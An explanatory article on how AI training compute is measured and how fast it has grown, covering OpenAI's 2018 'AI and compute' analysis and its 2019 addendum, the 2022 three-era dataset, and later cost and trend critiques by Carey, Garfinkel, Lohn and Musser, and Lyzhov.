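# How fast has AI training compute grown? OpenAI's 2018 analysis, the three-era dataset of 2022 and Epoch AI's later revisions

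## What is training compute, and how is a doubling time calculated from it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that computers perform to train a machine-learning model. The model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the computer runs the program on a batch of examples, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with the next batch. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives totals of roughly 3 × 10^4 operations for models of the early 1950s and nearly 10^24 for the largest models of early 2022.

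OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave a doubling time of 3.4 months for the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months for the period since 2010. Over five years, training compute would grow by a factor of about 200,000 at the first rate and about 1,000 at the second.

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds). That comes to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. In both OpenAI's analysis and the later datasets, a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

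OpenAI names three inputs to AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. Compute is the easiest to track because it is "unusually quantifiable", in OpenAI's phrase, whereas an algorithmic idea has no natural unit and data come in forms that are hard to compare (labelled photographs, text, a simulated game). Within many domains, more compute has also led fairly predictably to better performance. *Please Report Your Compute*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, adds that consistent figures would help to separate gains due to scale from gains due to new algorithms. Regulators use training compute too. The European Commission presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose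 AI Models* (2025).

### What the number leaves out

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are related in the same way as kilowatt-hours and kilowatts. A slow chip that runs for a year can perform more operations than a fast one that runs for a day.

Data centre capacity is also different from training compute. Companies often state capacity as electric power, which analysts then convert into a number of chips, and one data centre may serve many training runs and millions of users at once. OpenAI argued that the relevant number was the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the size of the biggest data centre, because compute per model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Limits on how many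 chips can usefully work on one model in parallel had kept individual training runs well below the total capacity available.

By convention, the count also includes only the final training run, which produces the finished model. Developers usually train many trial versions first, to choose the number of layers or the learning rate, and papers seldom report how much compute those trials used. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide to the methods below, recommends counting pre-training (the long first phase on general data) but not the trial runs.

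The omission is large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Their share of operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do.

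Training compute also excludes inference, the compute a company uses to run a finished model for its users. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, against about $5 billion on research and training together, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from press reports. A growth rate for training compute therefore does not measure how fast the AI industry's total use of computers is growing, and the two could move in opposite directions.

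### Two ways to estimate it

Few papers state their training compute outright, so analysts reconstruct it. OpenAI described two methods in 2018, and Sevilla and colleagues took both over.

The first method counts operations in the model's architecture. It starts from the forward pass, in which the model processes one example and produces an output. Each connection in the network multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations, so a forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per connection. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. For each layer the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass did. Forward and backward together therefore cost about three forward passes. The analyst multiplies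 by the number of training examples and by the number of epochs, meaning complete passes through the data:

training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs

In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the number of connections is close to the number of parameters. The formula therefore becomes 6 × parameters × examples × epochs, where each example is a token (a word or part of a word). Image networks like AlexNet apply the same parameters at many places in a picture, so the analyst must count connections instead.

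Some authors and software tools count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, because chips often execute the pair as a single instruction. Anyone who copies such a figure without doubling it will underestimate compute by a factor of two.

The second method ignores the architecture and looks at the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

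Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for one another across the network, and cannot always split the work evenly. OpenAI typically assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for most training) and 17% for ordinary processors. Epoch AI suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, and measured 30% to 75% in its own tests on single GPUs.

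A wrong guess about the number format can distort a compute estimate more than a wrong guess about utilisation. For the GPUs in papers from 2018, Epoch AI found an average peak of about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers. If a paper from that year does not mention the format, the choice alone can change the estimate by a factor of twelve. This is one reason Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current rulebook for its database, also allows inferring compute from a model's benchmark scores as a last resort when developers are secretive. Epoch AI flags these estimates because they cannot be used to study how scores depend on compute.

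### AlexNet by both methods

AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, is the usual worked example because its authors published enough to apply both methods.

To count the operations, OpenAI took 1.2 million training images, 90 epochs and 0.75 billion multiply-adds for each forward pass. Two operations per multiply-add and the factor of three for the backward pass complete the sum:

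1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI's own page gives 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The small gap presumably comes from rounding in the factors it printed.

For the hardware method, AlexNet's authors reported that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and 5.5 days are 475,200 seconds:

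2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, within 10% of the first answer. The agreement is partly luck, because the 33% is an assumption. The second method would have given 0.0035 with 20% and 0.0087 with 50%. OpenAI claimed only that its estimates were accurate to within a factor of 2 to 3 for models since 2012, and a factor of 10 for older ones. When Epoch AI applied both methods to a handful of models, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

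Those checks were possible only for well-documented models. Epoch AI now grades the database's entries by how accurate they are likely to be. With 90% probability, "confident" estimates should lie within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, is graded speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of how OpenAI trained it.

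### From a list of models to a doubling time

Analysts plot the base-10 logarithm of each model's estimated training compute against its publication date, because on a linear scale the newest models would make all the others look close to zero. AlexNet, at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, is at 17.7 on the logarithmic scale. Each unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM), and compute that grows by a constant percentage each year follows a straight line.

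Log-linear regression finds the straight line that passes closest to the points:

log10(compute) = a + b × date

"Closest" means that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. The number *a* sets the height of the line. The slope *b* is the growth rate in OOMs a year. Doubling is a rise of log10(2), or about 0.301 OOMs, and so takes 0.301/*b* years:

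doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / b ≈ 3.61 / b

A slope of 0.6 gives a doubling time of six months. Compute grows by a factor of 10 to the power *b* each year. The table converts the doubling times most relevant to this subject.

| Doubling time | Slope (OOMs a year) | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 months | 1.06 | 11.5× | about 205,000× | OpenAI, largest runs, 2012 to 2018 |
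| 5.7 months | 0.63 | 4.3× | about 1,500× | Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 |
| 9.9 months | 0.36 | 2.3× | about 67× | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015 to 2022 |
| 21.3 months | 0.17 | 1.5× | about 7× | Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 1952 to 2010 |
| 24 months | 0.15 | 1.4× | about 6× | Moore's law |

Because of rounding, some published figures don't exactly match the formula. Sevilla and colleagues print slopes to one decimal place, and their slope of 0.2 for the period before 2010 gives a doubling time of 18 months, not 21.3. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports growth of 4.4× a year since 2010 as doubling "roughly every six months", while the formula gives 5.6 months.

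Moore's law, in the last row, is the standard point of comparison. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles roughly every two years, though people often use the term loosely to mean that computing performance doubles at that rate. If developers always trained for the same length of time on the same number of chips, and each chip's performance doubled every two years, training compute would too. Faster growth has to come from other sources, chiefly more chips, longer runs or chips better suited to the task.

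If every compute estimate is too high by the same factor, the line moves up without changing its slope. Errors that differ between early and late models do change the slope, and the effect is larger over shorter periods. For example, if the true trend is 0.6 OOMs a year, the doubling time is 6.0 months. If the estimates are too low by a factor of two at the start of a ten-year period and too high by a factor of two at the end, the slope of a line drawn from the first point to the last rises by about 0.06 OOMs a year, and the calculated doubling time falls to 5.5 months. Over two years, the same errors add 0.3 OOMs a year, and the doubling time falls to 4.0 months.

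### Confidence intervals

A doubling time from sixteen models is less certain than one from seventy. Sevilla and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which needs no theory of how the errors behave. From a list of sixteen models, a computer draws sixteen at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some models appear two or three times and others not at all. It then fits a line to this sample and records the slope. After a thousand rounds, it discards the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results, and the remaining range is the 95% confidence interval. Sevilla and colleagues also multiply each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to account for errors in the estimates.

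For their sixteen large-scale models, the doubling time is 9.9 months, with an interval from 7.7 to 17.1. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because doubling time is the inverse of the slope, so the doubling time rises steeply as the line flattens. The interval is much wider for their thirteen game-playing systems, running from −4.1 to 35.5 months around a central estimate of 4.5. A negative doubling time is a halving time, so compute was falling in some of the reshuffled lists.

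The bootstrap measures how much the result varies when models are resampled from the same list, but it doesn't test whether the list contained the right models or whether a single straight line was the right shape to fit.

### How the analyst's choices move the slope

Six invented models can show how much those decisions matter. Models A, B, C and E come from laboratories with ordinary budgets, and D and F come from a rich company.

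| Model | Year | Compute (FLOP) | log10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2012 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 17.0 |
| B | 2014 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 18.2 |
| C | 2016 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 19.4 |
| D | 2016 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 21.0 |
| E | 2018 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 20.6 |
| F | 2018 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 21.8 |

Regression on different selections from this table gives the following results.

| Models in the fit | Slope (OOMs a year) | Doubling time |
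| --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 0.72 | 5.0 months |
| Only those up to 2016 (A, B, C, D) | 0.82 | 4.4 months |
| Only those from 2016 on (C, D, E, F) | 0.50 | 7.2 months |
| Only the largest model to date (A, B, D, F) | 0.86 | 4.2 months |
| Only the largest to date, up to 2016 (A, B, D) | 1.00 | 3.6 months |
| Ordinary budgets on their own (A, B, C, E) | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| Rich company on its own (D, F) | 0.40 | 9.0 months |

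Every row is calculated correctly from the same data, but the doubling times range from 3.6 to 9.0 months. The shortest comes from counting only record-setting models and stopping in 2016, just after D. The fitted line then rises from the ordinary budgets to the rich company's budget within four years, so a single jump in spending is measured as a growth rate. If the analysis starts in 2016 instead, it includes models with both kinds of budget from the first year, and the jump no longer affects the slope.

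With two separate lines, the jump still appears as a gap between them, since D used forty times as much compute as C in the same year. Neither line is steep, and neither slope includes that factor of forty. The line through D and F fits perfectly because it has only two points, so the fit can't be used to estimate its error.

The best selection of models depends on the question. Someone trying to predict what the most ambitious developers will do next has reason to look at record-setting models, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the most compute-intensive models are the most likely to advance the frontier. But they caution against fitting a trend to records alone, because a few outliers can dominate it.

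## What did OpenAI report in 2018 and 2019?

On 16 May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and compute*, a blog post by its researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They plotted the training compute of fifteen AI systems from 2012 to 2017 and fitted a trend in which compute doubled every 3.4 months. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959.

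### The fifteen systems

OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. It counted operations for most of them, estimated compute from chips and training time for "a significant minority", and in most cases confirmed the details with the original researchers. It published its calculations for eleven of the fifteen results. AlphaGo Zero is not one of the eleven, but iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, a news report on the post, gives its training compute as about 1,800 petaflop/s-days. Where the table has two figures, the first comes from counting operations and the second from chips and training time.

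| System | Year | Task | Petaflop/s-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Image recognition | 0.0054 / 0.0058 |
| Dropout | 2012 | Image recognition | 0.0021 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | 2013 | Image recognition | 0.0062 |
| DQN | 2013 | Atari video games | 0.000027 |
| Seq2Seq | 2014 | Translation | 0.085 / 0.093 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | Image recognition | plotted only |
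| VGG | 2014 | Image recognition | 0.098 / 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | Speech recognition | 0.30 / 0.25 |
| ResNets | 2015 | Image recognition | 0.117 |
| Xception | 2016 | Image recognition | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | Design of image networks | 22 / 31 |
| Neural Machine Translation | 2016 | Translation | 79 |
| Dota 1v1 | 2017 | Video game | plotted only |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | about 1,800 |
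| AlphaZero | 2017 | Go, chess and shogi | plotted only |

The selection criteria have no thresholds, so another analyst could apply them and get a different list. DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, seems not to meet the criterion "used a lot of compute for their time", since it used about 200 times less than AlexNet had a year earlier. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), which collected reactions the day after the post, reports that the journalist Dave Gershgorn called this outlier the most interesting part of the chart. Including such a low point in the early years also makes the fitted line steeper.

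OpenAI estimated that Google's production translation system took 79 petaflop/s-days to train. The published details (96 GPUs for nine days) come to only about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. But the production version trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the 2.5 by about 32, the geometric mean of that range. The true figure could be anywhere from roughly 25 to 250 petaflop/s-days.

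Neural Architecture Search is a method in which a computer trains many candidate networks to find a good design. OpenAI counted all 12,800 candidates, which is reasonable because the search was the published result. Each candidate took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of what AlexNet took. Counting only the winning network, under the usual convention of leaving out trial runs, would give a very different number.

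OpenAI acknowledged that its chart covered only research that used a lot of compute. It listed six influential results that had needed little, and said they had no bearing on its quantitative analysis. One was *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. OpenAI put its training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about fifteen times what AlexNet had used nearly five years earlier and about 1/20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero used in the same year. The other five, all from 2013 or 2014, were the Adam optimiser, an early translation model with attention, generative adversarial networks, word2vec and variational autoencoders. Each used 0.018 petaflop/s-days or less.

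### Checking the doubling time from the endpoints

Two systems are enough to roughly reproduce the headline result. AlphaGo Zero's 1,800 petaflop/s-days divided by AlexNet's 0.0058 is about 310,000, which matches OpenAI's "more than 300,000x". The number of doublings is

log2(310,000) ≈ 18.2

AlexNet won its contest in the autumn of 2012, and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero about 60 months later, in October 2017. Training compute doubled 18.2 times between the two systems, or once every 3.3 months. The line through all fifteen systems gives a doubling time of 3.4 months.

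The calculation isn't very sensitive to ordinary estimation errors. If AlphaGo Zero had used three times as much compute, the doubling time would be 3.0 months, and with a third as much it would be 3.6 months. But the result depends completely on choosing AlphaGo Zero as the last point, and the agreement with the fitted line can't show whether that system belongs on the same trend as the others.

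### The correction

The first version of OpenAI's post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and said that Moore's law, with an 18-month doubling period, would have produced only a 12-fold increase. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, preserves this wording from 17 May 2018. OpenAI later changed the doubling time to 3.4 months, the Moore's law doubling period to two years and the resulting increase to 7-fold. Most people now quote the revised version.

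The estimates behind the chart probably did not change, because the original caption, which AI Impacts also copied, already gave 3.43 months for the line of best fit. The 3.5 months in the text was presumably a loose rounding. The change to the doubling time for Moore's law matters slightly more, because it made the contrast stronger. Growth of 300,000 times is 25,000 times the growth expected from an 18-month doubling time and about 43,000 times that expected from a two-year doubling time.

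Both Moore's law figures fit a period of about five and a half years, roughly the time from AlexNet to the post. AlphaGo Zero came out only five years after AlexNet, and over five years Moore's law gives a factor of about 10 if the doubling time is 18 months and just under 6 if it is two years. The mismatch is small and doesn't change the conclusion.

OpenAI flagged the change. A feed copy of its opening paragraph has a footnote marker named "correction" directly after the comparison with Moore's law. OpenAI most likely made the correction in 2019, possibly together with the addendum. *The post-exponential era of AI and Moore's Law*, a column of 10 November 2019, quotes the new figures from an update that OpenAI had released "earlier this week". *On AI and Compute*, a forum post that refers to OpenAI's analysis as having come out "last May", still gives the old figure of 3.5 months. A university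 laboratory's website has a copy of the corrected opening dated 17 May 2018, but AI Impacts and Synced both reported the old figures on that day, so the laboratory probably added or edited its copy later.

### Four phases of hardware

OpenAI divided the history behind its chart into four "eras" based on how researchers used hardware. The table gives chip speeds in teraflop/s (10^12 operations per second).

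| Period | Chips in a typical large run | Peak speed of each chip | Petaflop/s-days | OpenAI's description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2012 | none given | none given | none given | Machine-learning researchers seldom used GPUs, so the results on the chart were hard to achieve |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1–8 GPUs | 1–2 teraflop/s | 0.001–0.1 | Few groups had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs |
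| 2014 to 2016 | 10–100 GPUs | 5–10 teraflop/s | 0.1–10 | Diminishing returns on data parallelism limited the value of larger runs |
| 2016 to 2017 | none given | none given | none given | New training methods, specialised chips and faster connections greatly raised the limits, at least for some applications |

Data parallelism is the simplest way to train one model on many chips. Each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of every batch, and the chips combine their adjustments to the model. Adding chips means either less work for each chip or larger batches. Beyond some size, a larger batch improves the model only slightly more than a smaller one.

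OpenAI named three approaches that loosened this limit after 2016: training with huge batches, architecture search and expert iteration. Architecture search could use hundreds of chips because the candidate networks train independently of one another. In expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, a program searches for better moves than its network would choose unaided and then trains the network to imitate them. It could also use hundreds of chips because many games can run at once. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, and faster links between chips helped as well.

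According to OpenAI, the growth came mainly from researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, and partly from custom hardware that performed more operations for a given price.

OpenAI's ranges support this for the middle of the period. Between 2012–2014 and 2014–2016, the geometric midpoint of the range for chips per run rose about 11-fold and the speed of each chip rose 5-fold, which together account for a factor of 56. Compute rose 100-fold, and longer training explains the remaining factor of about 1.8. At OpenAI's usual assumption of 33% utilisation, the ranges imply runs of roughly 3 to 19 days in the earlier period and 6 to 30 days in the later one.

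In its hardware-based estimates, OpenAI assumed that VGG was trained on four GPUs for 15 days at 5.1 teraflop/s each, and that Neural Architecture Search, two years later, used 800 GPUs for 28 days at 4.2 teraflop/s each. Compute rose more than 200-fold between the two, even though the chips were slightly slower, because the later system used far more of them for longer. Synced nevertheless reported that the growth in training compute was largely due to hardware development, nearly the opposite of what OpenAI had written.

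Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, told Synced that OpenAI had it "totally backwards". In his view, researchers like bigger toys and use whatever they can get, so the chart showed only that they had more resources. This is compatible with OpenAI's account of why the line rises. They disagreed about whether the extra compute was producing the progress, and counting operations can't settle that. OpenAI had conceded that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

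### The 2019 addendum

The addendum's chart shows eleven systems from before AlexNet. The oldest is the perceptron, an early neural network that OpenAI dates to 1959. Others include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text; ALVINN, which steered a van; TD-Gammon, which played backgammon; and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. Where possible, OpenAI's researchers rebuilt the old models in code and counted the operations automatically. Many of the papers left out details of their hardware, so these older estimates have a wider margin of error, a factor of ten.

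With these systems added, OpenAI described two eras instead of four phases, combining the three hardware phases after 2012 into one trend. In the first era, from 1959 to 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. In the modern era, from 2012 "to now", it doubled every 3.4 months. Compute would take 53 years to grow about 100-million-fold at the old rate, and seven and a half years at the new one.

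A tenfold error has little effect on a doubling time estimated over half a century. Doubling every two years for 53 years increases compute by about eight orders of magnitude. If the true increase were seven or nine orders of magnitude, the doubling time would be 2.3 or 1.8 years.

The version of Moore's law used matters more here than it did in the 2018 post. Over 53 years, doubling every 18 months gives about 450 times as much growth as doubling every two years. Training compute for the older systems followed the two-year version, which OpenAI had adopted in its corrected text.

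OpenAI also saw little trace of booms and "AI winters" in the compute that learning systems used. People usually divide the history of AI funding into these periods, with money and interest drying up in the winters. OpenAI's evidence is thin. Its chart shows no systems between the perceptron and NETtalk, which dates from 1987, so it has no data for the winter of the 1970s. OpenAI also noted that it had left out expert systems, which attracted much of the investment in those decades. These programs were built from hand-written rules, so they had no training run to measure.

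The modern half of the chart had not changed since 2018. Karen Hao (2019), in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising*, pointed out that it lacked Google's language model BERT, OpenAI's own GPT-2 and DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar. Its newest systems were still AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from 2017. OpenAI therefore wrote "to now" without showing data for almost two years of that period. Hao wrote that compute had grown 300,000-fold "in the last seven years", but OpenAI had measured that growth over five years.

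OpenAI thought it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion about the cause of the trend from the data alone. Its best guess was a combination of how much compute researchers could technically use and how much they were willing to spend.

### What OpenAI said about the future

In 2018 OpenAI saw "multiple reasons to believe that the trend in the graph could continue", though neither text gives a forecast with a date or a number. Many start-ups were developing AI chips, and some claimed they would substantially improve operations per watt within one or two years. Reconfiguring existing hardware might also make the same operations cheaper. Some of the new methods could in principle multiply each other's effect, for instance if every candidate in an architecture search was also trained across many chips.

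OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips, and physics to limit their efficiency. But it believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, compared with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". Companies also spent most of their neural-network compute on inference, so they could redirect existing chips to training or afford far larger fleets. OpenAI thought the trend could last "for several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough.

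If compute grew tenfold a year and its price stayed the same, the cost of one project would rise 200,000-fold, from $5 million to the world's entire hardware budget of $1 trillion, in a little over five years. Chips that doubled in performance per dollar every two years would add only about one more year. OpenAI's "several" years was therefore about the longest its own figures allowed. The 2019 column *The post-exponential era of AI and Moore's Law* was more pessimistic, arguing that this growth in compute could not continue and predicting that AI progress would level off before long.

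OpenAI concluded in 2018 that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This is weaker than predicting that the trend will continue, because someone who gave it even odds of stopping could agree. OpenAI added that past trends could not show how long this one would last or what would happen in the meantime. It still argued that even a reasonable potential for rapid increases in capabilities made it critical to start working on safety and malicious use straight away.

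Some readers, including people at OpenAI, drew conclusions from the trend that went beyond the post. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, reported that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used it to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Garfinkel thought the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion.

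The addendum, which Brockman co-wrote, was more cautious about the trend and did not mention AGI. OpenAI was now "very uncertain about the future of compute usage in AI systems", though it still found it difficult to be confident that the rapid growth would stop and saw many reasons why it could continue. The addendum dropped the words "in the short term" and gave no other time limit. OpenAI also changed its advice to policymakers, now suggesting that they consider more funding for academic research because some kinds of AI work were becoming too expensive for universities. It had already made that case in testimony to Congress that year, and had proposed shared computing clusters to the US standards agency NIST so that universities and companies could test AI systems together.

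## Did the 3.4-month doubling continue after 2018?

The 3.4-month doubling did not continue after 2018. The largest known training run in May 2020 was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. It took about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in October 2017, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have required about 550 times as much. It is harder to tell whether growth slowed after 2017 or had never been as fast as OpenAI estimated from fifteen systems.

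### How long could anyone afford it?

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that the trend would soon cost more than anyone could pay. He used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, at which compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of computation was falling far more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 years on the long-run trend and every 12 years on the recent one. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

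Carey started from a rough estimate of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero's compute, including experiments before the final run. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. The final run alone would also have cost $35 million at the price Google charged the public for its chips, and Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that.

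He then set two limits on spending. A company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the trend would reach that level in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that level in 5 to 6 years. If new hardware made compute 1,000 times cheaper on top of the expected price falls, the trend could last another 3 to 4 years. Overall, he estimated that it could last 3.5 to 10 years.

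Carey calculated that a tenfold increase in compute takes 0.97 years, but his cost formula mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With the correct value of 1.03, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. The company then reaches its limit after 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government after 4.5 to 5.5 years, a few months earlier than he said.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic. According to Carey, Brockman told a US House committee in 2018, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", using only proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction because he estimated that companies would drop out before then and that the government could keep going for only about another year.

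Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated OpenAI's analysis for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, in a report also titled *AI and Compute*. They extended the 3.4-month trend from 2021 and estimated its cost at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran constantly at peak speed. By the end of 2021, the trend implied a training run of just over a million petaflop/s-days, costing more than $450 million. The table shows when one training run would match the cost of very large projects if the price of compute stayed the same.

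| Comparison | Cost | When the trend reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | the whole economy | June 2026 |

Cheaper compute would delay the last date only slightly. The date would move to November 2026 if a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, and to May 2027 if it bought twice as much every two years.

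The supply of chips sets a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would need all the data-centre chips in the world for three years. If the supply was ten times their estimate, the trend would reach this point a year later.

Lohn and Musser also doubted that developers could coordinate so many chips. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model, ran on 4,480 GPUs, with eight copies of the model each spread over 280 of them. When developers split a model over more chips, the chips spend more time passing results to one another. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to end within two or three years at the latest, and thought it might already have ended.

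These calculations are convincing as upper limits. Because the trend is so steep, even a large error in the price or the budget changes the date by only a year or so. But they can't show when growth will slow, because it may do so long before anyone runs out of money. This seems to be what happened, since GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, while Carey's limit for a company was $20 billion.

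Actual costs also grew more slowly than in either projection. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of a final training run rose about tenfold every two years between 2009 and 2022. That figure comes from 124 systems, not just the most expensive ones, so it is only a loose check on forecasts for the largest runs.

### Was fast growth good news for AI progress?

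OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Carey added that the trend might pass some interesting milestones before the money ran out. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. His median estimate for this was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2018), Garfinkel argued that the same data could just as easily be a reason to expect less progress in AI. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each doubling must have produced less improvement than they thought. Faster growth would also reach its financial and physical limits sooner. If compute was one of the main drivers of progress, progress should slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level of capability.

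Garfinkel considered this the default reading, because people in other fields usually worry when inputs rise quickly. Drug companies, for example, have increased research spending exponentially while developing new drugs at a steady rate.

Garfinkel discussed one way to defend the optimistic view. Suppose some fixed amount of compute, perhaps comparable to the brain's, is nearly enough to train systems that can do a large portion of what people can do. Faster growth would then bring that point closer, say from ten years away to five. But this argument requires estimating the threshold, showing that the trend would reach it before stalling, and showing that compute was almost all that was missing. Garfinkel thought it would be very difficult to do all three convincingly. He also pointed out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, so their trend matters less if progress depends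 on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

His pessimism depends on the growth rate as much as Brockman's optimism does. If compute generally doubled every six months rather than every 3.4 months, each doubling produced more progress than the OpenAI figure implies, and the limits are further away.

### The largest runs after AlphaGo Zero

In spring 2021, Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* added newer systems to OpenAI's chart (seven, by Sevilla and colleagues' count). He found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the previous three years. A system on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Lyzhov knew of no such system, and concluded that the trend had ended at about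 the time OpenAI published it.

According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. That implies a doubling time of 53 months. The usual figures of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero and 3,640 for GPT-3 give a ratio of almost 2 and a doubling time of 32 months.

For a while, the answer also depended on how much compute had been used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. An earlier estimate on the same forum assumed that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days and arrived at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have put AlphaStar roughly on the trend when DeepMind announced it in January 2019. In the comments under his post, Lyzhov replied that this was probably a misreading, because the agents had trained one after another and 14 days was the length of the whole project. Using DeepMind's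 later paper, he counted 12 agents training for 44 days and got 2 × 10^23. Another comment said that he had confused chips with boards, which hold several chips, and that the right figure was 6 × 10^22. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, and by the lowest, AlphaStar used less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

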